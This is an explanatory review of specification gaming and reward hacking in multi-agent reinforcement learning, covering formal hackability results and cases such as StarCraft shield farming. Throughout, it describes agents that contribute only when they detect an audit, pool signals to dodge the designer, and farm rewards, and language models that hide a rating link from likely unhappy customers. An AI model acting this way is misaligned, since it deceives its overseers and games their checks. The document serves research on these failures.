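# Specification gaming and reward hacking in multi-agent reinforcement learning

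## Background: several learners, one reward scheme, and what counts as gaming it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment as team-mates, rivals or something in between. Examples include robots sharing a warehouse, units in a simulated battle, and programs negotiating a price. Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, happens when an agent earns the reward in a way that does not serve the designer's purpose in offering it.

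The designer wants the agents to achieve an *intended goal* but usually can't give that goal to a learning algorithm directly. The algorithm instead receives a *proxy reward*, a number that a computer can calculate at each step. This number depends on a *reward condition*, which is some checkable state of affairs such as damage dealt, a partner's score or a passed test. Even a single agent can satisfy the condition without achieving the goal. With several agents, whether the condition holds depends partly on what the others do, which gives each agent more to exploit.

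### Several learners in one game

At each time step the environment is in some *state* s, and the agent picks an *action* a. Its *policy* π is the rule it picks by, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability in each state. A reward r follows, the state changes, and the cycle repeats. Training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

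where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much the future counts.

With n agents, this becomes a *Markov game*. Every agent picks an action, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on all the actions: agent i receives rᵢ = Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). Its expected return therefore depends on every agent's policy, but its training can change only its own. An agent's best policy is a best reply to the others' current policies, so it changes as they learn. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes this effect as non-stationarity.

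The designer also has to decide who gets which reward. Under a shared *team reward*, all the functions Rᵢ are the same, so no agent can gain at another's expense. But a team reward is a less clear signal of each agent's contribution, because an agent that stands idle while its team-mates win gets the same reward they do. Individual rewards give each agent more information about its own contribution, but they can set the agents against each other.

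The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known *social dilemma*. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Here, two agents choose simultaneously, and each cell lists the row agent's reward first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

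Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. An agent that considers only its own reward defects either way, and two such agents earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 by cooperating.

Suppose the designer now adds the partner's reward, multiplied by a weight w, to the agent's own. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 + 3w and defecting yields 5, so cooperating is better when w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5w and defecting yields 1 + w, so cooperating is better when w is above 1/4. Any w above 2/3 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does, and w = 1 gives the team reward. This removes the dilemma only by changing the rewards, so the designer can't infer from it what the agent would do without the extra term.

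Repeated play between the same two agents can also sustain cooperation, because each can punish the other for defecting. *Tit-for-tat*, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Against it, defecting once and then cooperating again gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, which lowers the total discounted reward whenever γ is above 2/3. Learners do not reliably discover this. In the experiments that Dharna and colleagues recount, independently trained agents kept defecting in the repeated game. Agents learned tit-for-tat when researchers used LOLA, in which each agent takes into account how its actions will alter what its opponent learns.

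How well agents cooperate also depends on which partners they are tested with. *Self-play* pairs agents that trained together, and *cross-play* pairs agents that trained separately. Suppose two robots must pass each other in a corridor. One training run may settle on keeping left and another on keeping right. Both pairs will score perfectly in self-play, but a robot from one run will collide with a robot from the other. A high self-play score can therefore reflect either a real skill at getting past other robots or a habit that works only with the training partner. Cross-play helps to distinguish the two, but a low cross-play score can also have causes other than gaming, such as the incompatible conventions in this example.

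### What counts as gaming

In the 2020 DeepMind post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to flip the block upside down instead. They attribute the failure to the task description, not the learning algorithm, which worked as intended. A stronger algorithm can make the problem worse because it may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

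Researchers use "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" in slightly different ways. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but developers or users did not intend it. They note that some researchers reserve "reward hacking" for exploits that arise during training, while others use it for any exploitation of a scoring function. Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms and divide cases by whether the designer must fix the reward or the environment. The environment needs fixing when the reward is reasonable but the environment has a bug or a missing rule, such as a wall that agents can slip through. They call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and environment together make up the task.

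Bad or unfriendly behaviour is not specification gaming when the rewards match exactly what the designer intended. A poker program that bluffs its opponents out of their chips is selfish, but it is succeeding at its task, because its designer wanted it to win chips.

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a different failure, in which the reward is right but the agent learns the wrong goal. Suppose a robot is rewarded for handing parcels to a colleague who always stands by the door during training. The robot may learn to carry parcels to the door rather than to the colleague. When the colleague moves, it keeps piling parcels by the door and earns no reward. The lack of reward distinguishes this from specification gaming, in which the agent earns reward while failing to do what the designer wanted.

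An outside attacker who falsifies the scores or feeds an agent doctored observations causes a security failure, and the attacker's aims explain the result. But Krakovna and colleagues count tampering by the agent itself as specification gaming, reasoning that any reward function used in the real world has a physical form, on a computer or in somebody's head, which an agent might be able to reach.

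These distinctions are less clear in practice, and with several learners they break down in specific cases. The defector in the table above is gaming the reward scheme only if the designer meant the scheme to produce cooperation. A researcher who chose those payoffs to find out whether selfish learners cooperate has an answer, and nobody has gamed anything. An engineer who gives warehouse robots the same payoffs, hoping that they will help each other move more goods, has a specification problem. The payoffs and the learned policies can be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from the agents' behaviour alone whether defection is gaming.

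The attacker's behavior is also hard to classify. If one learner corrupts another's reward, the victim's designer sees an attack from outside, while the designer of the whole system sees one of their own agents exploiting a gap in the rules.

Misgeneralisation and gaming can also occur together, when an agent learns to exploit scores in training and keeps doing so in tasks it has never seen. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for this in language models by comparing four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In test settings that differed from the training tasks, the further-trained model gamed its instructions more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger on coding tasks, which were part of the training, than on other tasks. This is consistent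 with a habit carried over from training, but the comparison is confounded because some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

Designers often want solutions they did not think of, which makes gaming hard to identify under any definition. Krakovna and colleagues mention a move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which startled experts and proved pivotal in the game. They place it on the same spectrum as the flipped Lego block and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. This hardly matters for a board game, where everyone agrees on what winning is, but it matters a good deal for a team of agents whose designer specified a reward without stating the purpose of the teamwork.

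### Where the known cases come from

Much of what researchers know about specification gaming comes from collections of anecdotes. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by merging older lists and taking contributions from other researchers. The evidence in a copy of their spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, is mixed. Many entries cite a published paper, but one relies on a tweet by someone who had connected a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum, which learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back, and another relies on a Hacker News comment. The entry on a game agent that made a key reappear notes that this may be an intended feature of the game. Another entry describes a space game whose computer-controlled pilots acquired monstrous weapons, but the quoted explanation is a networking fault, which may not involve learning.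 Most entries concern a single learner. One of the few clear exceptions is a game of hide-and-seek between two teams that trained against each other.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is a more careful collection of anecdotes. Digital evolution breeds programs or simulated creatures by copying, mutating and selecting them, often by a fitness score that works much like a reward. The organisers put out a call on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers who had run the experiments supplied the accounts and co-authored the paper, which is good evidence that the events took place. Two of the paper's four categories, misspecified fitness functions and the exploitation of unknown bugs, fit the definition of gaming. The other two cover welcome surprises, namely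 results better than anyone expected and solutions that resemble those of living things.

*AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, extends the exercise to the rest of machine learning. It contains 26 anecdotes representing the work of over 100 researchers. Dharna and colleagues count 16 of them as newly documented, told by the scientists themselves, and the other ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers. Sometimes only part of a "newly documented" story is new. In one case of apparent collusion between agents, the experimental design was published in 2020 and the account of what went wrong is new. The researchers never fully established how the agents did it. The collection is still the most useful of the three for multi-agent learning, because it has first-hand testimony about exploits by teams that earlier papers left out. It excludes most tests built to see whether a model will deceive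 or manipulate, and keeps to behaviour that researchers found while studying something else.

None of these lists shows how often agents game their rewards. The compilers asked for surprises (the 2026 call added "especially if it could be seen as unsafe"), which left out training runs that went as planned. The lists also omit an unknown number of exploits because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers tend to treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish the repaired experiment. Without a count of the runs in which an agent could have cheated and did not, 60 examples can't show whether the problem is common or rare.

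Measuring how often agents game a reward requires a test that gives each of them the same opportunity to do so. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight such settings for language models. In one, a model works in customer service and must send each customer a link for rating its performance. Omitting the link proves little by itself, so the researchers measure how much more often the model omits it for abusive customers, who would presumably rate it badly, than for friendly ones. Every leading model tested gamed at least some of the time in a majority of the settings. Grok 4 gamed the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 the least. Their makers have since replaced all three models. These rates hold only for situations in which the experimenters had planted an exploit, and each test scores one model working alone, so the results don't measure how often agents that learn together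 exploit a shared reward scheme.

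## The common structure: a reward tied to a condition the agent can detect

When a designer wants a joint outcome but ties the reward to a condition, each agent learns during training how to meet that condition, and it can also learn to recognise when the condition applies. It can then make an effort only at those times, since the reward gives it no incentive to do what the designer wanted at other times.

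How much an agent can recognise depends on what it observes. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a Markov game in which each agent has its own *observation function*, which extracts part of the state. The agent must choose its action based on that part alone. If its observations contain no clue about whether a reward is on offer, even a very capable agent can't behave differently when it is. But designers don't always know which clues the observations contain. For example, warehouse robots might learn that inspections happen in the morning, or that human forklift drivers slow down when an inspector is near.

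### An audit that the agent can see coming

In an invented example, a warehouse robot can either clear a shared aisle or make its own deliveries in each round. Clearing the aisle counts as a contribution and reduces the robot's reward by 1. The designer wants a contribution in every round but has time to audit only half the rounds, chosen at random. A contribution earns 3 in an audited round and nothing in any other. The average reward for a contribution is therefore 1.5, which is more than the 1 the robot gives up, so the scheme looks sound.

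Now suppose that the robot sees a signal before it acts, and that the signal correctly indicates whether there is an audit with probability q. At q = 1/2 the signal is worthless, and at q = 1 it is perfect. Because audits happen in half the rounds, q is also the probability of an audit once the signal has indicated one. The robot's expected gain from contributing is then:

- after an audit signal, 3q − 1, which is positive for every q from 1/2 upwards;
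- after a no-audit signal, 3(1 − q) − 1 = 2 − 3q, which is positive only when q is below 2/3.

A robot that considers only its own reward therefore contributes in every round when q is below 2/3, and only after an audit signal when q is above 2/3. If the signal's accuracy rises from 66% to 67%, total contributions fall by half, although neither the robot's objective nor the payments have changed.

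At q = 0.9 the robot contributes in 90% of audited rounds, 10% of unaudited rounds and 50% of rounds overall. The designer sees only the audited rounds, so the records show 90% compliance. The robot earns an average of 0.85 per round, up from the 0.5 it would earn by always contributing. The designer's total spending does little to reveal the problem, because it falls only from 1.50 to 1.35 per round, but each contribution now costs 2.70 instead of 1.50. Above the threshold, a better signal raises the compliance rate in the audit record and lowers the robot's contribution rate in unaudited rounds. With a perfect signal, the record would show 100% compliance, and the robot would never clear an aisle in an unaudited round.

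The designer could pay more or audit more often. With a payment of b, the threshold becomes 1 − 1/b, so a robot with a 90% accurate signal would contribute in every round only if the payment exceeded 10. With the payment kept at 3, the designer would have to audit about 82% of rounds to get the same result. Removing whatever reveals the audit may be much cheaper, if the designer can find it.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, derive a more general version of this problem. They build on the work of the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. In Wang and Huang's model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which are scored. The agent gives a scored aspect the weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an unscored one only (1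 − λ)wᵢ, where wᵢ is what the aspect is worth to the designer, rᵢ is the evaluator's weight on it, and λ is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's aims, drives the agent. Suppose one aspect is scored and another is not, all weights equal 1, λ = 1/2, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The designer would want an even split, but the agent puts 80% of its effort into the scored aspect.

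Clearing the aisle splits into a scored task during audits and an unscored task at other times only if a signal lets the robot tell the two situations apart. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. In the warehouse, someone would have to watch the unaudited rounds without the robot noticing.

Their result follows rather directly from the weights they assume. A single overall score fails when it leaves out aspects of quality or weights them wrongly, not, as they claim, because it compresses many aspects into one number. An agent that maximised a score equal to the designer's true valuation would divide its effort perfectly, and a team reward that measured the whole joint outcome would be such a score.

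### What other agents add

With several agents, the reward condition can include a co-player's behaviour. Suppose the designer now gives two robots a reward of 3 each only if both contribute in an audited round. If neither ever contributes, a robot that starts contributing alone loses 1 each time, so neither has a reason to start. If both always contribute and their signals are less than 67% accurate, neither has a reason to stop. The same reward rule can therefore sustain either full cooperation or no cooperation.

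They also support an outcome in between. Suppose each robot has its own signal, 65% accurate and independent of the other's, and the partner contributes only after an audit signal. After a no-audit signal, the chance that there is an audit and the partner contributes is 0.35 × 0.65, or about 23%. Contributing then returns about 0.68 on average and costs 1, so the robot does better by not contributing. After an audit signal, the chance is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, which makes contributing worthwhile. Each robot therefore does best by following its signal when the other does the same. At this accuracy, a robot rewarded for its own contributions alone would contribute in every round.

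A co-player's behaviour can also reveal whether a reward is available. Suppose again that the robots are paid separately. One has a 90% accurate signal of whether a round is audited, while the second has no signal but moves later and can see what the first did. The first robot contributes in 90% of audited rounds and 10% of unaudited ones, so its behaviour is also a 90% accurate signal. The second robot does best by copying it. To an observer, this would look like reciprocity, because the second robot cooperates only when its partner does.

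Communication can make weak signals useful. Two robots with independent signals, each 65% accurate, both contribute in every round if they act alone. If they tell each other what they saw, and both signals indicate no audit, the probability of an audit falls to about 22%, and contributing is no longer worthwhile. They still contribute whenever either signal indicates an audit, so each contributes in 88% of audited rounds and 58% of unaudited ones. Neither robot would behave this way based only on its own observations, so testing the robots one at a time would miss it.

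Agents can influence their co-players as well as observe them. A robot can block a partner's path or do the partner's work for it. It can also act just to find out who its partner is, as in the handshakes described in a later section. Agents can also influence what their partners learn. Several *opponent-shaping* methods are designed to do this, including LOLA, which produced tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of interacting agents fail, describes these methods as limited to relatively simple agents and environments, with no real transfer to language-model agents by early 2025. Cruder influence needs no special method, because any agent whose actions affect a co-player's rewards also affects what that co-player learns.

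Checking all this takes much more work as the number of agents grows. Wang and Huang point out that each pair of interacting software tools adds something to evaluate, so the amount of evaluation has to grow with the square of the number of tools or it will cover a shrinking share of what matters. They leave systems of several agents to future work, but the same count applies to pairs of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190.

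### When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

Since designers can't avoid proxies, it would help to know which ones are safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

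J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the score under one function and worsens it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are *unhackable*, and increasing the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards only cleaning the attic, this proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the proxy but lower under the true reward. If the owner rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic, and only half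 the time, has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

A reward function is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same return, and two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policy set contains an *open set*, any unhackable pair of non-trivial reward functions must be equivalent. Roughly, an open set is a region in which one can slightly raise or lower the probability of any action and stay inside. The set of all stochastic policies contains such a region, as do the set of policies within some small distance of the best return and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Considering only policies that a good learner might plausibly reach therefore doesn't avoid the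 problem.

The proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of rewards, in which the reward for each state and action is weighted by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to choose that action in that state. If policies are points in a space of these visit counts, then the policies with equal return under a given reward function lie on a flat surface. When the surfaces of two reward functions tilt differently, policies in the wedge between them score better under one function and worse under the other than a policy where the surfaces meet. An open set of policies always includes some in such a wedge. There is no wedge only when the surfaces tilt the same way, in which case the two reward functions rank policies identically.

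A finite list of policies, however, may have no member in the wedge. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite list, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, which the original proof required but the stated result omitted.

The single-robot audit example illustrates both results. The true reward is the number of contributions, and the proxy is what the robot earns.

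| Policy | Contributions per round | Robot's reward, q = 0.6 | Robot's reward, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never contribute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribute only after a no-audit signal | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.35 |
| Contribute only after an audit signal | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Always contribute | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At q = 0.9 the pair is hackable, because following the signal earns more than always contributing but produces half as much. At q = 0.6 the pair is unhackable among these four policies, because none earns a higher proxy reward than another while earning a lower true reward. It becomes hackable if the robot can randomize. Contributing after half of the audit signals and never otherwise earns 0.2 and yields 0.25 contributions per round, while contributing only after no-audit signals earns 0.1 and yields 0.5. With randomization allowed, the proxy and the true reward agree completely only at q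 = 1/2, when the signal carries no information.

Yet a robot that finds its best policy at q = 0.6 still contributes in every round. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts any disagreement between the two rewards, however small, even if it involves policies that training would never reach. The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with a low proxy score and an excellent true score makes the pair of rewards hackable, although an agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to find that policy.

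*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition too restrictive and argues that a better one should distinguish reasonable proxies from reward functions unrelated to the true reward, and should set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but applies it to only two policies, a trusted reference policy and the best policy under a repaired proxy. The repaired proxy and the true reward then form an unhackable pair, because the best policy under the proxy does at least as well as the reference policy on both. This guarantee is useful for the policy a designer is about to deploy, but it doesn't cover policies the agent might learn later.

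### Applying the theorem to games

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers one agent in a fixed environment. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that rewards depend only on the current state and action. In a Markov game, the environment is not fixed. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines an agent's expected return only for its own policy together with the other agents' policies, so the agent's policy alone has no single value J(π) to rank.

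Freezing the co-players solves this. If they choose their actions by fixed probabilities that depend on the current state, their behaviour becomes part of the environment. The chance of moving from state s to state s′ when agent i takes action aᵢ is then

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ is a combination of the co-players' actions, π₋ᵢ is the probability that they choose it, P is the game's own transition rule, and the sum runs over all such combinations. Averaging the agent's reward in the same way leaves an ordinary single-agent problem, to which the theorem applies. Co-players with memories need a larger state that includes what they remember.

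The conclusion then holds only for those co-players. In the corridor example, the better side for a robot to keep to changes if its partner has the opposite habit. A designer who has checked a proxy against one set of partners may have to check it again when those partners change.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares two transition rules under a fixed reward, one real and one imagined by a planning agent. It shows that on any policy set containing an open set, the two rules rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank every pair identically or one of them gives all policies equal value. The paper concerns a single agent, but a change of co-players also replaces one transition rule with another. The result carries over if the agent's reward depends only on the state and its own action, so that the new co-players don't change the reward too.

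The same paper bounds the size of these reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a change in the co-players shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most one percentage point in total. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and the ranking of two policies can reverse by a margin of up to about 0.83. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 and the margin can reach about 50. These are worst cases, but small changes in a partner's behavior can matter a great deal to an agent that plans far ahead.

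Treating the whole team as one agent gets around this when the team shares a reward and acts under central control, since a single policy then picks everyone's actions. But agents that act independently can't produce every joint policy. For example, two robots tossing separate coins can't arrange to go left together half the time and right together the other half. The set of joint policies that independent agents can produce contains no open region of the full set, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a safe proxy exists for them.

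### Manheim's five failure modes

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) proposes five failure modes for systems of several optimising agents: accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial optimisation, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option. Each agent in the paper's models has a goal and a metric that imperfectly represents it, and the agents do not explicitly coordinate. The five modes vary widely in how well they fit the pattern of a reward tied to a condition the agent can detect.

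Adversarial optimisation fits this structure best. One agent, the opponent, learns where another agent's metric is unreliable and exploits the errors. In one of Manheim's toy models, the victim's goal is to make some quantity high, but it observes only a noisy reading of that quantity. The opponent's goal is to make the quantity low, and it can observe how noisy each reading is. It selects the noisiest cases, so the victim pursues high readings that have little to do with the real quantity. Like the warehouse robot, the opponent benefits from detecting when a proxy fails, but the proxy belongs to another agent.

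In input spoofing and filtering, an agent changes what others can detect. It feeds a victim false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence, for example by discouraging reviews from people likely to be dissatisfied. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured behavior closely resembling this hiding of evidence when customer-service models left out the rating link for abusive customers. That was a plain case of gaming because the models deceived their evaluator.

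Goal co-option is more direct, because the opponent can rewrite the reward condition without working out when it holds. The opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on, and uses this control to alter the victim's reward function, its outputs or the labels it learns from.

Accidental steering fits this structure only partly. It occurs when several agents together push a system past a point that at least one of them did not anticipate. In one model, each agent raises its own variable, and the shared goal rises with the total up to a threshold, then falls. With a threshold of 10, three agents at 3 each are safe. If each moves to 4, every agent's proxy metric rises but the shared goal falls. This happens because the agents can't see one another's variables, so showing them the total would help if they care about the shared goal. In the audit example, extra information has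 the opposite effect, because the robot uses it to avoid work.

Coordination failure, in which agents with compatible goals waste resources by competing for them, fits this structure least well. Suppose two agents have 10 units each and divide a resource in proportion to their bids. They get half each whether both bid 1 or both bid 5, but bidding 5 leaves each agent with 5 units to use the resource instead of 9. This can happen without any agent misreading or exploiting a reward condition. It becomes specification gaming if a designer rewards each agent for the share it captures but wants the resource put to good use.

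Manheim's definition also leaves out an important class of exploits. He defines a multi-agent failure as one in which other agents' actions lead an agent to harm its own outcome, but the warehouse robot's reward goes up when it follows its signal. Treating the designer's goal as the robot's real goal would make dodging audits fit the definition. It would also make every case of gaming a self-inflicted loss, and hide the difference between an agent that a rival has tricked and an agent that benefits from a bad scheme.

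Manheim acknowledges part of this gap. His examples mostly involve two parties or individually harmless agents, and he says the list would exclude agents that coordinate to manipulate the system. He mentions collusion and payments between agents only briefly, as things that can create or magnify the other failures. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls his focus on over-optimised metrics helpful for some risks but too narrow for others. Its definition of collusion includes agents with complementary interests whose cooperation is unwanted, which it describes as "jointly *misaligned*". The two robots that pool their 65% accurate signals are a small example. Sharing raises each robot's earnings from 0.50 to about 0.59 per round and leaves only the designer, who isn't a player in the game, worse off.

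## Farming team rewards and shaping bonuses

In some tasks, agents can bring about the reward condition themselves, and if they are rewarded every time, they may keep doing so instead of finishing the job. The reward they exploit is usually a *shaping bonus*, which is extra reward for intermediate steps. Designers add these bonuses because the outcome they want is often too rare early in training for agents to learn from. For example, a soccer team that kicks at random may play thousands of games without scoring, so a reward for goals alone would be zero whatever the players did. Rewarding ball contact gives the players something to learn from, but they may then pursue contact instead of goals.

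### Shield farming in StarCraft

The best-documented team case comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II that researchers use to compare multi-agent learning methods. Each agent controls one soldier and sees only its surroundings, while the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) define the goal as the share of battles won, and a team that runs out of time loses. SMAC offers a reward that matches this goal, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the default is a shaped reward, which the designers encouraged everyone to use to keep results comparable.

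Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, spell out the default. At each time step, every agent receives the same reward:

health and shield points removed from enemies + 10 for each enemy killed + 200 for winning.

A scaling factor then makes a clean win worth 20. Units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that absorb damage before they lose health, and these shields recharge after a while without a hit. The team receives reward for each shield point it removes, including points it has removed before.

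Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents had the chance to eliminate a Protoss enemy, they let it recover its shield, damaged it again and repeated the cycle.

In an invented battle, a single enemy has 50 shield points and 100 health points. Winning earns the team 50 + 100 + 10 + 200 = 360 and ends the game. Removing the shield earns 50, and the team can repeat this each time the shield recharges. Seven removals earn 350, and eight earn 400, which is more than winning right away. Removing the shield eight times and then killing the enemy would earn even more, 710, but the team would have to leave the kill until the last moment. The observations that Samvelyan and colleagues list don't include a clock, so agents without memory would struggle to time the kill.

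Discounting discourages farming only if it is steep enough. Once the shield is down, finishing the enemy earns 310. Suppose the shield takes ten steps to recharge and be removed again. With γ = 0.99, waiting reduces the present value of the 310 by about 30 but adds a shield reward worth about 45, so the team does better to wait. Ten steps later it faces the same choice. With γ = 0.98, waiting reduces the present value by about 57 and adds only about 41, so the team finishes the enemy at once.

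Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021) ran into the same exploit in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* while testing a learning algorithm called MA-Trace. The agents controlled three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which fight at close quarters. In the plotted training run, the agents soon won almost every battle, but then their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The median win rate over ten runs was 0%, compared with 78% to 100% on the other 13 SMAC tasks.

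A Zealot has 50 shield points and 100 health points, the same as the invented enemy. A clean win against five Zealots earns 1,000 points before scaling, of which 250 come from the kills and the victory bonus. Removing all five shields one more time also earns 250 points.

This exploit looks a lot like good play. The intended tactic in this battle is *kiting*, in which the Stalkers shoot, retreat while the Zealots chase them, and shoot again. If they retreat for slightly too long, the Zealots' shields recharge. The agents were cooperating to raise the proxy reward, and may have done so very well, because any Stalker that killed its target would have reduced the future reward of all three.

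Not every algorithm trained on the shaped reward learns the exploit. Zawalski and colleagues list win rates of 98% to 100% on the same battle for three other methods. A fourth, COMA, scored 0%, but it also scored 0% on six other tasks, so it probably never learned to fight well. MA-Trace's return rose as its win rate fell, which is evidence of gaming. The researchers could see this because SMAC counts wins separately from the reward, but they would have recorded a success if they had stopped training earlier.

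Dharna and colleagues write that the exploit was patched, but the default reward seems to have remained vulnerable to it. Zawalski and colleagues encountered the exploit two years after SMAC's release, and Michalski and colleagues noted in 2023 that regeneration can push returns above the nominal maximum of 20. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still gives the damage-based formula. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it too, alongside a sparser reward for kills and wins but not damage. The sparser reward removes the incentive to farm shields, since an enemy can die only once, but it gives agents much less feedback while they learn to fight.

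Ng, Harada and Russell recount an older example from robot soccer in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). David Andre and Astro Teller had rewarded a program for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The program learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Single agents farm rewards in the same way. Dharna and colleagues retell the story of a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

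### Bonuses that are easier to earn than the task

A bonus can draw an agent away from its task even if the agent can earn it only once. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse how this happens when a language model receives one reward for its main task, such as a correct answer, and another for something easier, such as a short answer. They train one model at a time, so the result is not multi-agent, but the same analysis applies to an agent that receives a bonus on top of its team's reward.

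In their model, an agent chooses between two strategies. The easy strategy always earns the bonus and earns the main reward with probability η. The hard strategy earns both with probability η, and otherwise earns the main reward alone with probability ρ. If each reward is worth 1 and the designer adds them up, the easy strategy earns 1 + η on average and the hard one earns 2η + (1 − η)ρ. The easy strategy is ahead by

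(1 − η)(1 − ρ),

which is positive whenever both probabilities are below 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the hard strategy solves the task 91% of the time and the easy one 10% of the time, yet the easy strategy earns 1.10 and the hard one 1.01.

Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO, a common training method for language models, then converges on the easy strategy from any starting point. The proof covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher score for earning one of them than for earning neither.

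In their experiments, the small open model Qwen3-4B solved 63% of held-out maths problems within four attempts when trained for correctness alone, with answers averaging 310 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they gave equal weight to a reward for answers under 200 tokens, it solved 22%, and its answers shrank to 9 tokens, about enough for a bare guess. Reducing the bonus to a tenth of the total weight didn't help. In another test, they deliberately planted a flaw by giving a bonus for negative answers. Reducing that bonus to a tenth of the total weight prevented the collapse in Qwen3-4B but not in a smaller model.

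Their remedy is to pay the bonus only when the main task succeeds. With main reward M and bonus B, each either 0 or 1, the agent receives

M(1 + λB)/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0, a correct but long answer gets 1/2, and a correct and short answer gets 1. With these rewards, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of the problems with answers averaging 175 tokens. The partial reward for a long correct answer seems to matter, because rewarding only answers that were both correct and short did no better than adding the two rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes a similar idea in two systems that reward an agent's use of a tool according to whether it helped the final result, rather than only whether the tool ran successfully.

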